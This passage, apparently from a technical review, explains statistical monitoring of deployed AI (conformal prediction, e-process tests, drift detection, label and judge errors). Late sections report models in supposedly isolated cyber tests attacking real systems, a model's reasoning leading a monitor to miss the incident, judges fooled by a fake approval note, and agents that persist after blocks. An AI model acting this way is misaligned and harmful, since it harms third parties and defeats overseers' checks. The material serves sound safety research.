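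The long-run average loss then approaches the target for any sequence of data, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The proof is nearly the same as before, so it requires feedback in every round. The loss must always be below the target at the strictest setting and above it at the loosest. The company meets the first condition if its strictest setting removes all personal details, and the second if it counts only emails that contain such details.

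Feldman and colleagues tested this on a model that estimates the distance to each point in a road scene. They wanted the true distance to fall within the predicted range for 80% of pixels. Over 2,000 test images, average coverage was 80.00%, but the average range was 18 metres wide. That would be too wide to judge the distance to a nearby car, although the average includes distant parts of the scene, where precision matters less.

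The method can also control several losses at once. In the road example, a second target could limit how often coverage is poor in the centre of the image. A company could set one target for all personal details and another for medical details, if someone labels both.

### Smaller steps on stable data

A fixed step size can make coverage unstable even when the data distribution never changes. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) analyzes a version of the update that adjusts the threshold directly. It proves that with a fixed step, independent draws from one distribution and an unchanging model, coverage is 0% infinitely often and 100% infinitely often, so the gate would keep returning to the two extremes of the useless strategy.

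The theorem gives no limit on how long these returns take, and with small steps they are extremely rare. At γ = 0.005, the office gate's true miss rate would stay between about 3% and 7% nearly all the time. At γ = 0.05, the gate would often block everything, because a single miss lowers the working level by 4.75 percentage points.

Angelopoulos and colleagues solve this by shrinking the steps over time. They recommend a step in round t proportional to t^(−1/2−ε), where ε is a small positive number. These steps shrink slowly enough for the threshold to reach the right value from any starting point, but fast enough for it to settle there. If the data are independent draws from one distribution and the scores vary continuously, the miss rate at each moment approaches 5%, which is a much stronger guarantee than an average of 5% over time.

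A bound still holds for arbitrary data, but it is weaker. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the step in round t is t^(−0.6). After a year of 36,500 violations, the observed miss rate is guaranteed to be within 3 percentage points of the target, compared with about half a point for a fixed step of 0.005. Small steps also make the gate slow to respond to a late shift. The company can enlarge the steps again when it suspects a shift, and the long-run guarantee still holds if it does so rarely enough and the steps do not become too small.

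*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) shows that this trade-off extends beyond one algorithm. An online method can match split conformal prediction on stable data and still have a long-run bound for arbitrary data, as long as the bound shrinks no faster than 1/√T. Requiring a bound that shrinks faster can make coverage oscillate even when the data are stable. The bound for a fixed step shrinks in proportion to 1/T, which is fast enough for this oscillation to occur.

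### Recalibrating after a detected shift

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* defines regret differently, using the gate's true miss rate in each round, given everything it has learned so far. Each round adds the distance between that rate and 5% to the regret. For the gate that ignores the actions, this distance is 5 points when it blocks everything and 95 when it releases everything, and it averages 9.5. Errors in opposite directions cannot cancel, so low regret means that the miss rate is close to 5% most of the time.

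The paper's algorithm, DriftOCP, keeps its threshold fixed for blocks of 3, 9, 27 and so on rounds, and sets each new threshold using the previous block. During a block it also checks whether misses are too frequent or too rare. After each label it considers every stretch of the current block that ends with the latest round, and calculates

|misses − 5% of rounds| / √rounds

If this exceeds a limit for any stretch, the algorithm declares a shift and starts again with short blocks. Without checking every stretch, too many misses in one week could cancel out too few in the week before. Unlike a detector based only on scores, this test uses labels, so it could detect the ban on sharing customer lists.

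If the data change abruptly N times in T rounds, the average distance from the target is at most about √((N + 1)/T), ignoring constants and logarithms. With three changes in a year of 36,500 violations, that is about 1 percentage point. A similar bound holds for gradual drift. There is also a proof that no method of this kind can do substantially better in the worst case.

These results require that the cases be independent, although their distribution may change, and that the scoring model be trained on separate data. An attacker who adapts to the gate's past decisions would violate the independence assumption. A second version allows the model to keep learning, as long as its training is stable enough.

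The 1-point figure leaves out large constants. The theorem sets the limit at 24√log(4τ), where τ is the round in which the current block began. For the block that begins at violation 3,280, the limit is about 74. Even if the gate missed every violation from then on, the algorithm would need about 6,000 misses, or 60 days, to declare a shift. A company would want a much lower limit, but the theorem would not cover a lower one.

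### Predicting collisions

Lin and colleagues applied adaptive conformal inference to safety monitoring in two driving simulators. Their monitor predicts whether a car will come too close to an obstacle within the next five time steps. They chose to predict danger directly because unusual inputs are not always dangerous. For example, a controller in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole performed well on average when they changed the pole's mass.

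A neural network predicts the car's path, and the monitor calculates how much clearance will remain beyond a required minimum. It raises an alarm if the predicted clearance is smaller than a safety margin. Adaptive conformal inference sets that margin, with a target error rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005. An error occurs when the prediction overstates the clearance by more than the margin. The monitor can check for an error only after the five steps have passed.

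Wider margins cause more false alarms, so Lin and colleagues also retrained the path predictor on cases it had predicted badly. They kept the original as well, and the monitor used whichever predictor suited the current conditions.

In the first simulator, a small car drove along a hallway using distance sensors, some of which the researchers disabled or made noisy. In the second, a race car that had trained with one other car on the track faced up to five. The table gives recall (the share of dangerous situations that the monitor predicted), precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and timeliness (the average warning in time steps, with a maximum of five):

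| Safety margin | Five sensor rays missing | Noisy sensors | Up to five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48%, 100%, 2.9 | 79%, 97%, 4.0 | 82%, 71%, 4.2 |
| Split conformal | 56%, 85%, 3.1 | 90%, 79%, 4.5 | 90%, 67%, 4.5 |
| Robust conformal | 45%, 87%, 2.8 | 63%, 87%, 3.6 | 77%, 71%, 4.1 |
| Adaptive | 56%, 92%, 3.1 | 96%, 61%, 4.8 | 97%, 54%, 4.9 |
| Adaptive, with retraining | 94%, 76%, 4.8 | 98%, 79%, 4.9 | 98%, 59%, 4.9 |

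The shifts here were larger than robust conformal prediction allows for. Its coverage and that of split conformal prediction both fell below 90%. The adaptive method's coverage stayed within its theoretical limits, but these are loose for short runs. The hallway runs lasted at most 200 steps, at which point the theorem guarantees only about 80% coverage.

With noisy sensors or extra cars, the adaptive margin predicted more of the dangerous situations than the other margins did, but 39% to 46% of its alarms were false. Retraining reduced the false alarms in both cases.

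When sensor rays were missing, the adaptive margin predicted only 56% of dangerous situations, no more than split conformal prediction. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits errors over all time steps. Most steps are safe, so a monitor can meet a 10% error target even if many of its errors occur just before a collision. Retraining raised recall to 94%, but the theorem does not guarantee that improvement.

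Lin and colleagues also assumed that the monitor had access to the exact positions of the car and all obstacles. A simulator can provide these, but a real car has to estimate them from its sensors. If the estimates are wrong, the errors the monitor records may be wrong too, and the guarantee would then apply to the recorded errors instead of the real ones.

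## Sequential tests whose bounds hold at every moment

Adaptive conformal inference bounds the average miss rate over a long stream, but it gives no confidence level for the results on a particular day. A company that checks its gate every day needs a test it can repeat indefinitely without raising the chance of a false alarm.

Ordinary tests are not designed to be repeated as data accumulate. They divide the gap between the observed rate and the target by its standard error, and raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold that chance alone would exceed 5% of the time. Suppose the gate's true miss rate is exactly on its target of 5%, and the company tests it after 100 violations, after 10,000 and after a million. At each new test 99% of the data are new, so the result is nearly independent of the earlier ones and has its own 5% chance of a false alarm. If the company keeps testing in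 this way forever, a false alarm is certain.

Statisticians have known this since at least the 1940s, and one of them later called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The practice is still common. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted to checking their results for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. The lead author of a famous study on "power posing" later disavowed its conclusion, partly because the team had checked the effect after every batch of subjects.

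### Evidence as winnings

An e-process avoids the problem by measuring evidence as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1, never bets more than they have, and bets against a hypothesis at odds that are fair or unfavorable to them if the hypothesis is true. If they become rich, the hypothesis is probably false.

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) defines an e-process as a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and, if the hypothesis being tested is true, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the observer stops. The observer can use any stopping rule that depends only on what has happened so far, including stopping once the quantity rises above 1.

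Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how often such a gambler gets rich. If the hypothesis is true, then for any α between 0 and 1,

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α at 5%, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however long the game lasts.

To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching $20. The odds are never favourable, so they end with at most $1 on average. A 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20 already contributes $1 to that average, so the chance can't be higher.

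*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) examines why the true chance is usually lower over a limited period. The gambler often passes $20 instead of landing exactly on it, may still have money when the period ends, and may face odds that are worse than fair.

The idea is much older than the terms "e-value" and "e-process", which statisticians have used for only about five years, according to Ramdas and Wang's *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2024). Researchers have since applied the approach to many kinds of monitoring, including checking a running system against a formal probabilistic model, as in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026).

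### Certifying the release error rate

Suppose the company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the office assistant's released actions are violations. Its auditors read randomly chosen releases one at a time and bet against the hypothesis that each has at least a 5% chance of being a violation, given everything before it. After each release, they multiply the evidence by

1 − λ(x − 0.05)

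where x is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean release, and λ is the size of the bet. With a bet of 0.5, a clean release multiplies the evidence by 1.025 and a violation multiplies it by 0.525. If exactly 5% of releases are violations, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1, so the game is fair.

The evidence reaches 20 after 122 clean releases in a row, because 1.025¹²² is just over 20. Each violation along the way costs about 26 more clean releases. Other bets give different results:

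| Bet | Clean release | Violation | Clean releases to reach 20 | Extra clean releases per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | × 1.01 | × 0.81 | 302 | 21 |
| 0.5 | × 1.025 | × 0.525 | 122 | 26 |
| 1.0 | × 1.05 | × 0.05 | 62 | 61 |
| 1.053 (largest permitted) | × 1.053 | × 0 | 59 | No recovery |

The largest permitted bet can certify the gate fastest, but after a single violation the gambler has nothing left to bet and the test can never certify it. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* calls this "betting the farm" and advises against it.

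The best bet size depends on the true error rate. A bet of 0.5 is ideal if 2.6% of releases are violations. If the true rate is 4%, the gate still meets the target, but with a bet of 0.5 the evidence shrinks on average and will probably never reach 20. A bet of 0.2 would reach 20 after about 2,700 audited releases.

The auditors can change the bet as they learn, as long as they choose each bet before seeing its result. They can also divide the starting dollar between several bets and add up the winnings. If they put half on the largest bet and half on 0.2, the total reaches 20 after 71 clean releases. A violation wipes out the money on the largest bet but not the money on 0.2.

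At 500 audits a day, auditing 122 releases takes about a quarter of a day. This assistant would meet a 5% limit even without a gate, and much lower limits require far more audits.

The result does not require the releases to be independent or exchangeable. However, it shows only that the release error rate was below 5% at some point. If the company changes the assistant the next day, the evidence may not apply to the new version, though it remains valid for the old one.

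The same game can detect a rise in the gate's miss rate. If the company bets that the rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, each miss doubles the evidence and each catch multiplies it by 0.947. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) estimates the detection time by dividing the logarithm of the alarm threshold by the average growth in the logarithm of the evidence per case. Here that gives 3.00/0.0207, or 145 labelled violations, which was rounded to roughly 150 earlier.

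That estimate depends on betting on the right change. If the miss rate rises to 7%, the evidence tends to shrink, so the company will probably never get an alarm. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* makes the same point about a classifier that drifts in an unexpected direction, and suggests reconsidering the bet when the evidence stops growing.

### Raising an alarm only when errors increase

A change in the data does not always harm a model's performance. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give an example in which one of two classes falls from 70% of cases to 30%. If the model separates the classes well, it remains accurate, and an alarm would lead to expensive, unnecessary retraining. They therefore test whether the model's error rate, or another measure of loss, has risen by more than a chosen tolerance.

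Their method compares two bounds. The company uses old labelled cases to calculate an upper bound on the original error rate. As new labels arrive, it also updates a lower bound on the current rate, using a confidence sequence so that it can look after every case. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on current rate > upper bound on original rate + tolerance

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

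Suppose the office gate missed 50 of 999 old violations and the company tolerates an increase of 2 percentage points. The upper bound on the original miss rate is about 6.5%, so the lower bound on the current rate has to exceed 8.5% to show a larger increase. If the miss rate doubles to 10%, even an ordinary bound for a single look would need about 1,500 violations, or 15 days, to get there. A confidence sequence takes longer because it is wider. The wait is long because the gap between the two measured rates has to cover the uncertainty in both, as well as the tolerance.

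The method needs true labels for at least some of the new cases, though they can arrive late. The loss must also have a fixed upper limit, because one enormous loss could otherwise change the average at any time.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's bounds based on betting assume that all new cases have the same expected loss. Other bounds in their paper allow the error rate to keep changing during deployment, but they track the average risk since monitoring began, which makes a late deterioration hard to see. If the gate's miss rate is 5% for 100 days and then jumps to 10%, the average takes another 233 days to reach 8.5%. A company would need to restart the test periodically or use a version designed to detect a change at an unknown date.

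### Betting on ranks

A conformal test martingale combines betting with the ranks used in conformal prediction. For each new case, the test calculates a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of cases seen so far that are at least as unusual as the new one. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and earlier ones don't help predict the next, so a gambler who can predict them has evidence that something has changed.

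One simple bet multiplies the evidence by 1.5 − p, where p is the new p-value. An unusual case with a p-value of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45, and a very ordinary one with 0.95 by 0.55. If all new cases came from the more unusual half of the old distribution, the evidence would typically reach 100 after about 21 cases. If the distribution never changes, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, by Ville's inequality.

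However, any departure from exchangeability can trigger an alarm, even a change that makes predictions more reliable. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by reweighting the old cases to match the new inputs, much as weighted conformal prediction does. The p-values should then stay uniform if only the mix of inputs has changed and the weights are right.

WATCH runs two martingales side by side. One looks only at the inputs, and when it finds a change it tells the software to start reweighting. The other, the main martingale, also uses the labels and raises the alarm. Together they suggest what has happened:

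| Change in inputs found | Main alarm | Diagnosis | Office example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Mild shift; reweighting is enough | More payments at the end of the month |
| Yes | Yes | Inputs too different to reweight | A new kind of work |
| No | Yes | Relation between inputs and outcomes has changed | The ban on sharing customer lists |

Prinster and colleagues simulated a mild shift in data from a US survey of medical spending. The inputs changed after the first 500 of 3,000 test cases, and coverage with ordinary conformal prediction rose above its 90% target. The standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH narrowed its prediction intervals and raised no alarm. In a test with small photographs, WATCH raised no alarm when a slight change in brightness affected fewer than half the images, but it did when 70% of them had the most severe change.

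They also changed the relation between inputs and outcomes, and measured how many cases each method needed to detect the change. They tested both the guarantee on ever raising a false alarm and a weaker one, under which false alarms are at least 20,000 cases apart on average. For the office gate, that would mean at most one false alarm every 200 days on average.

| Data | WATCH, at most 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same guarantee | WATCH, 20,000 cases between false alarms | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same guarantee |
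|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times faster under the stronger guarantee, but it tests for any pattern in the p-values that reweighting cannot explain, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas test for a higher error rate. An alarm from WATCH therefore does not establish that the model is making more errors. A company might use WATCH to decide when to pay for more labels, and the slower test to decide whether to withdraw the model.

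The 1% limit on false alarms is also guaranteed only if the weights are exactly right. In practice the software estimates them, and in Leong's experiments on safety classifiers the weights often collapsed, so an alarm may result from a poor estimate. WATCH's diagnosis of the cause has no guarantee either. If the inputs and their relation to outcomes both change, WATCH will probably identify only the change in inputs.

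The first four versions of the paper also omitted a condition that the theory needs, which Prinster and colleagues call bag sufficiency. It allows each new case to depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Using Claude Opus 5 to review the theory during revision led them to the gap. They now give a counterexample with three observations. The condition holds automatically in the setting they tested, where only the mix of inputs changes, so the omission doesn't affect their experiments. The condition might fail for an AI agent whose next action depends on the order of its previous ones.

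### Certifying a model that is still learning

Khosravi and Huo developed Conformal Selective Acting for a language model that a company keeps training after deployment. The method releases an answer only if the model is confident enough, and aims to keep the release error rate below a limit at every moment. In their tests, the model answers each question five times, and its confidence is the share of answers that agree.

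The method runs a separate game for each of 15 possible confidence thresholds, using the same formula as the office auditors. A verifier program marks every answer as passed or failed, including those the method withholds. A threshold's evidence changes only when that threshold would have released the answer.

To keep the total chance of a false certificate at 10% across all 15 thresholds, each threshold needs evidence of 150 instead of 10. With a 5% limit and a bet of 0.5, reaching 150 takes 203 clean answers. The software adjusts each bet to the results so far and never bets more than half the permitted maximum, so one failure cannot reduce the evidence to zero.

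The method uses the loosest certified threshold and releases nothing until a threshold is certified. The theorem's bound is the limit plus the shrinking margin mentioned earlier and an allowance for drift. With the settings in the main tests, the probability that this bound holds at all times is at least 80%.

Khosravi and Huo report no breaches in any of their three main sets of tests:

| Test | Streams | Breaches | Settings in which the method released nothing |
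|---|---|---|---|
| Eight sets of medical, legal, financial and other questions, with limits from 5% to 30% | 480 | 0 | 15 of 48 |
| Two of those sets, mostly in orders chosen to cause failures | 160 | 0 | 9 of 16 |
| Five models that continued training, with 10,300 newly generated answers | 100 | 0 | 0 of 5 |

The competing methods did worse than Conformal Selective Acting on the eight question sets, with one limit chosen for each set. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the limit in every stream. Conformal risk control stayed within it but released no answers on six of the sets. Conformal Selective Acting released between 29% and 72% of answers.

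Khosravi and Huo say that, of the ten methods compared, only theirs both respected the limit and released answers in every setting, but their detailed results show that it released nothing in 9 of the 16 settings with altered orders. At the 5% limit in their hospital example, it released answers for only one of the eight question sets, a set of school maths problems. Refusing to answer is right if no threshold is safe, but a hospital could not use a system that refuses so often.

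The tests also covered less than the number of streams suggests. The 480 streams came from eight fixed sets of 565 to 2,880 answers, and each stream repeated one set 30 times in random order. The 16 settings with altered orders are a harder test, although three of them also used random order. In one of the others, easy medical questions came before hard ones, which the model failed about 2.7 times as often. Learn then Test, which sets its threshold once, exceeded a 20% limit in all ten streams in that setting.

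The tests excluded breaches during the first 500 released answers. In the live maths test, Khosravi and Huo also counted a breach only if the error rate exceeded the limit plus the theorem's margin. They recorded none, although the limit was 40% and the running error rate reached 57.7% after the first 500 releases. The hospital's contract has no such margin and applies from the first answer.

### The conditions behind the certificate

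The guarantee covers only failures that the verifier detects. Khosravi and Huo simulated a noisy verifier by reversing up to 20% of its verdicts at random, and the error rate stayed below the 30% limit. Consistently missing the same kind of failure would be more dangerous than making random errors. If a program that checks medical answers recognises only half of the dangerous ones, a certified error rate of 5% could mean a true rate of 10%.

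A fast and reliable verifier would also remove much of the need for the method. In one test, the check took 59 microseconds. A hospital with such a verifier could check each answer before releasing it and block every failure, which would reduce the measured error rate to zero. Certificates are more useful when checking every answer before release is too slow or expensive, as with human auditors.

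Khosravi and Huo offer a version for this case, which checks a random sample of answers. They tested it on 20 streams of maths problems at each sampling rate:

| Answers checked | Streams with a breach | Answers before the first certificate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 of 20 | 70 |
| Half | 3 of 20 | 138 |
| One in five | 6 of 20 | 312 |
| One in ten | 6 of 20 | 705 |

Six breaches in 20 streams rule out a guarantee that holds on every stream, but they are compatible with a theorem that holds at least 80% of the time. If each stream had a 20% chance of a breach, six or more breaches would occur about one time in five.

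The theorem also assumes that the error rate never falls as the threshold becomes looser, so any threshold stricter than a safe one is also safe. Khosravi and Huo adjust the confidence scores on held-out data to make this assumption hold, but further training could undo the adjustment, for example by making the model confidently wrong about one drug while it remains accurate in cases where it is less confident.

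The limit on drift is the hardest condition to meet. In the basic version, certificates are permanent, so the method keeps using a certified threshold even if a later training update raises its error rate to 15%. A second version cancels all certificates on a fixed schedule, and new ones then require roughly 100 to 400 answers from the model. Between resets, the theorem still requires that the loosest safe threshold not become stricter, or that the company add an allowance for drift.

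Khosravi and Huo measured this drift in the live maths test, which had eight rounds of 100 problems with training in between. The loosest safe threshold appeared to become stricter three times, and the error rate near the threshold rose by a total of about 40 percentage points. If that drift was real, adding it to the 40% limit gives a bound of at least 80%, which is higher than the model's 51% error rate without any gate.

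The researchers set the allowance to zero instead, and the drift may indeed have been noise. The model's accuracy varied between 40% and 56% over the eight rounds, and with 100 problems per round, chance alone would produce about that much variation. But in that case the experiment barely tested how the method handles drift. They also shuffled the answers when they built the longer test streams, which mixed answers from before and after each training update.

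After each update, a company can reduce the danger by starting a new bet, this time that the release error rate has risen. If an update raises the rate from 5% to 15%, a bet on that increase would typically reach 20 after about 43 checked releases, of which six or seven would be failures. Each new bet has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a company that updates its model weekly should expect two or three false alarms a year.

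## Which assumptions hold after deployment

Every approach described so far depends on assumptions that can fail after deployment. The table uses the office gate's miss rate as the example for split and online conformal prediction.

| Approach | What it assumes | What it then guarantees | Data needed in use | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static proof | The specification and world model match reality | The property holds for every input in scope | None, except to check the world model | The proof still holds for the model but not for the real system, and nothing gives a warning |
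| Informal monitoring | The monitor recognises harm when it sees it | Nothing | Records of what the system did | Harm goes unnoticed for an unknown time |
| Split conformal | New violations are exchangeable with the calibration cases | An average miss rate of at most 5% | None, unless the company recalibrates | The miss rate can rise to any level without a warning |
| Online conformal | A correct label follows every violation, and the gate can block everything | A long-run miss rate close to 5% for any sequence of data | A label for every violation, released or blocked | The bound applies to recorded errors instead of real ones |
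| Anytime-valid test | Labels are correct, and auditors choose cases without regard to the outcome | A limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm or issuing a false certificate | Labels for a random sample | False alarms or false certificates become more common than stated |

The statistical methods that assume least about the world need the most labels, so they are the most exposed to problems with labelling.

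### Isolation that wasn't there

In September 2026 Anthropic published an account of the four incidents described earlier, in which cybersecurity tests that it believed were isolated had internet access. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies on a simulated network built by an outside partner. In seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours, the models got into real systems. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the cyber safeguards of released models. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had actually been isolated.

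Anthropic first searched for incidents in about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. This search missed other transcripts in which a model had access, including one from January 2026 that contained the fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The wider search found no other cases as severe.

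The models' own judgments about whether they were acting on real systems were also unreliable. Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 each output the model had received during its incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probably from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning after an action clearly treated the new evidence as real only about 1% of the time.

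A formal model could have exposed this mistake immediately. If a network is isolated, the probability of a connection to a public server is zero. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* points out that a monitor can raise an alarm as soon as it observes something the model rules out. One logged connection would have been enough, provided the log came from the network itself, because a transcript can mention a public address when no connection was made.

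### Checking a probabilistic model in use

Most world models assign probabilities to events instead of ruling them out, so a single observation rarely refutes them. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, check such a model by scoring its predictions. "Alignment" here means agreement between the model and the real system. Before each step, the model gives a probability for every possible next state. The monitor then observes what happens and calculates a score, such as the Brier score:

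score = sum over all outcomes of (predicted probability − 1 if it happened, or 0 if not)²

Suppose the office assistant's world model assigns a 90% probability to a supplier confirming a payment within a day. A confirmation scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and a missing confirmation scores 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. If the model is right, the average score is 0.18. If suppliers confirm only 70% of payments within a day, the average rises to 0.50.

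The monitor reports a range around the average score so far. After t observations, the range extends in each direction by

[√(2.13Ng + 1.76σ²g²) + 1.33σg] / t

where σ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores (2 for the Brier score), and N measures how much the scores have varied: it adds up the squared differences between each score and the previous average, and is never less than 1. For an error probability δ, g is 2 log(π log N / √6) + log(2/δ).

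With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these ranges contain the true average expected score, so the company can check the range after every payment. If the true confirmation rate were 70%, the company would need roughly 200 payments to establish with 95% confidence that the average is above 0.18. The theorem requires only that the score has fixed limits and that the outcome's probabilities are settled before the model makes its prediction. Those probabilities can change over time.

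A score is hard to interpret on its own. An average of 0.50 is poor for this world model, but a perfect model of a coin toss would also score 0.50. Henzinger and colleagues therefore offer a version that compares two models on the same data, and they find that it can often identify the better one after a few hundred observations. Another version gives more weight to important events, such as leaving a state that is permanently safe according to the model.

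All of these scores measure past performance, so they do not provide the limit on future modelling errors that Dalrymple and colleagues' (1 − ε)ⁿ formula needs. The monitor also needs data on the outcome. If a colleague forwards a customer list to a private account, the company may have no record of it, and then the world model's prediction about forwarding cannot be checked.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* describes a monitor that raises an alarm when reality falls outside a range of models. A single model learned from limited data is almost certainly slightly wrong, so an alarm about it would be expected. In the paper's example, an agent moves left or right along a row of cells, and under the model each move has between a 65% and 85% chance of succeeding. In reality, wind makes 95% of moves to the right succeed, but only 55% of moves to the left.

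The monitor tests the model by betting against it. For a move to the right, one permitted bet multiplies the evidence against the model by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. Even at the model's highest success rate, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the evidence isn't expected to grow if the model is right. With the wind, the average multiplier is 1.065. The evidence would then typically take about 67 moves to the right to reach 20, the alarm threshold for a 5% limit on false alarms.

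The Brier score can fail to reveal the wind. If the agent moves left and right equally often, 75% of all moves succeed, as a model with a 75% success rate would predict, and the average score is 0.375 with or without the wind. A monitor detects the wind only if it takes direction into account. The paper's new monitor can use features such as direction, and it missed fewer mismatches than earlier monitors across 925 tests in 23 simulated environments. But someone still has to choose the features, and an unsuitable choice leaves the monitor unable to detect the mismatch, even though its guarantee against false alarms still holds.

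### Late, missing and wrong labels

Online conformal prediction needs labels but no model of the world. With immediate labels, the one-sided limit allowed the office gate at most 11 misses above its 5% target. Suppose each label arrives a week late, after another 700 violations. If an attacker finds a kind of violation that looks harmless, the gate will miss all 700 before the first label arrives, and another 11 before it blocks everything. The same proof still works, but the limit rises from 11 to about 676. After a year, the miss rate could be as high as 6.9%.

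The late labels also make the gate overcorrect. The 711 misses reduce its working level from 5% to about −333%, and each caught violation raises it by only 0.025 percentage points, so the gate would block every action for about 140 days. An administrator would surely reset it long before then, but resetting restarts the count that the guarantee depends on.

A sequential test tolerates delayed labels better, provided that the delay does not depend on the label. Suppose auditors clear harmless releases on the same day but send suspected violations for a legal review that takes ten days. Every label in the first ten days is clean. The test from the previous section, with a bet of 0.5, would certify an error rate below 5% after 122 of these labels, even if a fifth of the releases were violations. To avoid this, the company can process labels in the order auditors drew the cases and wait whenever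 the next label is missing.

Selective auditing can do more damage than delay. If the auditors use their 500 daily readings to check all 135 blocked actions and 365 randomly chosen releases, they find all 95 blocked violations each day but only about one released violation every five days. Counting only the violations they find gives a miss rate of about 0.2%, when the true rate is 5%.

The auditors can correct this because they know each release had a 3.7% chance of being read. Each violation they find among the releases therefore represents about 27. The corrected estimate is right on average but noisy. If they found six such violations in 30 days, a standard 95% interval for the miss rate would run from about 2% to 11%. If they read only the most suspicious releases, no weighting could recover the violations that look harmless, because those would have no chance of being read.

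Online conformal prediction would make the uncorrected error worse, because it loosens the threshold until 5% of the *labelled* violations are misses. If auditors label every blocked violation but only 3.7% of the released ones, the true miss rate at that point would be about 59%, but the company would record a miss rate of exactly 5%, its target.

Companies may use an AI judge to label everything, but its mistakes can swamp a low error rate. Suppose a judge recognises 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. Among the day's 9,865 releases, it flags four of the five violations and about 99 harmless actions, so the apparent release error rate is about 20 times the true one. If the company knows both of the judge's error rates, it can correct the estimate:

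true rate = (share flagged − false flag rate) / (share of violations recognised − false flag rate)

However, the correction is very sensitive to the judge's assumed false flag rate. If the rate is 0.95% and the company believes it is 1%, the formula gives an error rate below zero. People could read the 103 flagged actions and remove the false alarms, but this would not reveal the violation that the judge missed.

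Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders in its investigation and could not check all their verdicts by hand, so it has more confidence in comparisons between experimental conditions than in absolute rates from a single grader. A grader that misses a fifth of harmful actions in both conditions can still show which condition has more. This works only if the grader makes similar mistakes in both, which may not be true if one condition produces more persuasive explanations.

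Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have caught the earlier incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. A monitor like this could perform well on ordinary labelled violations and still fail when the agent has wrongly reasoned that a harmful action is acceptable. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably.

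Attackers can mislead a judge. Ray kept the request the same but showed 11 judges a short added note claiming an administrator's approval. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of them. Ray proves that if such changes can raise the miss rate by at most η, a gate calibrated to 5% has a miss rate of at most 5% + η under attack. A company could compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, but it would first have to show that η is below 5 points for every possible attack of that size.

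### When a block changes what comes next

Even perfect labels of past actions may not predict how an agent will behave once a gate starts blocking it. Ray proves this with two agents that each propose two actions. A judge gives every action the same score, so the gate can't tell violations from harmless actions. Each agent's first proposal is a violation with probability q. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is always harmless. If the gate blocks it, the cooperative agent proposes something harmless, but the persistent agent proposes a violation with probability p.

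Without a gate, the two agents produce records with the same statistical pattern, because the difference between them appears only after a block. To prevent all violations, a gate must block both agents' first proposals. It can then allow the cooperative agent's second proposal, but it must also block the persistent agent's second. The expected number of harmless actions blocked is

cooperative agent: 1 − q

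persistent agent: (1 − q) + (1 − p)

If q is 20% and p is 60%, these are 0.8 and 1.2 harmless actions per task. A company that assumed its agent was cooperative might block only the first proposal. If the agent were persistent, a violation would get through in 60% of tasks, compared with 20% without a gate. The company could not have predicted this from any amount of data collected without blocking, because a cooperative agent and a persistent one would have produced the same data.

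Another of Ray's examples shows how misleading a judge's scores can be. An agent's first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time, and 80% of those proposals are violations. The rest get a low score, and 20% of them are violations. A gate that blocks only high scores would seem to leave a 12% risk per task. But when the gate blocks a proposal, the agent makes another, which gets a low score but is a violation 60% of the time. The true risk is therefore 36%, only slightly better than the 44% without a gate.

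A gate can block fewer harmless proposals if its decisions depend on what it has already blocked. To keep the risk below 5% in this example, the best such gate blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per task, compared with 1.14 for the best gate with one fixed threshold.

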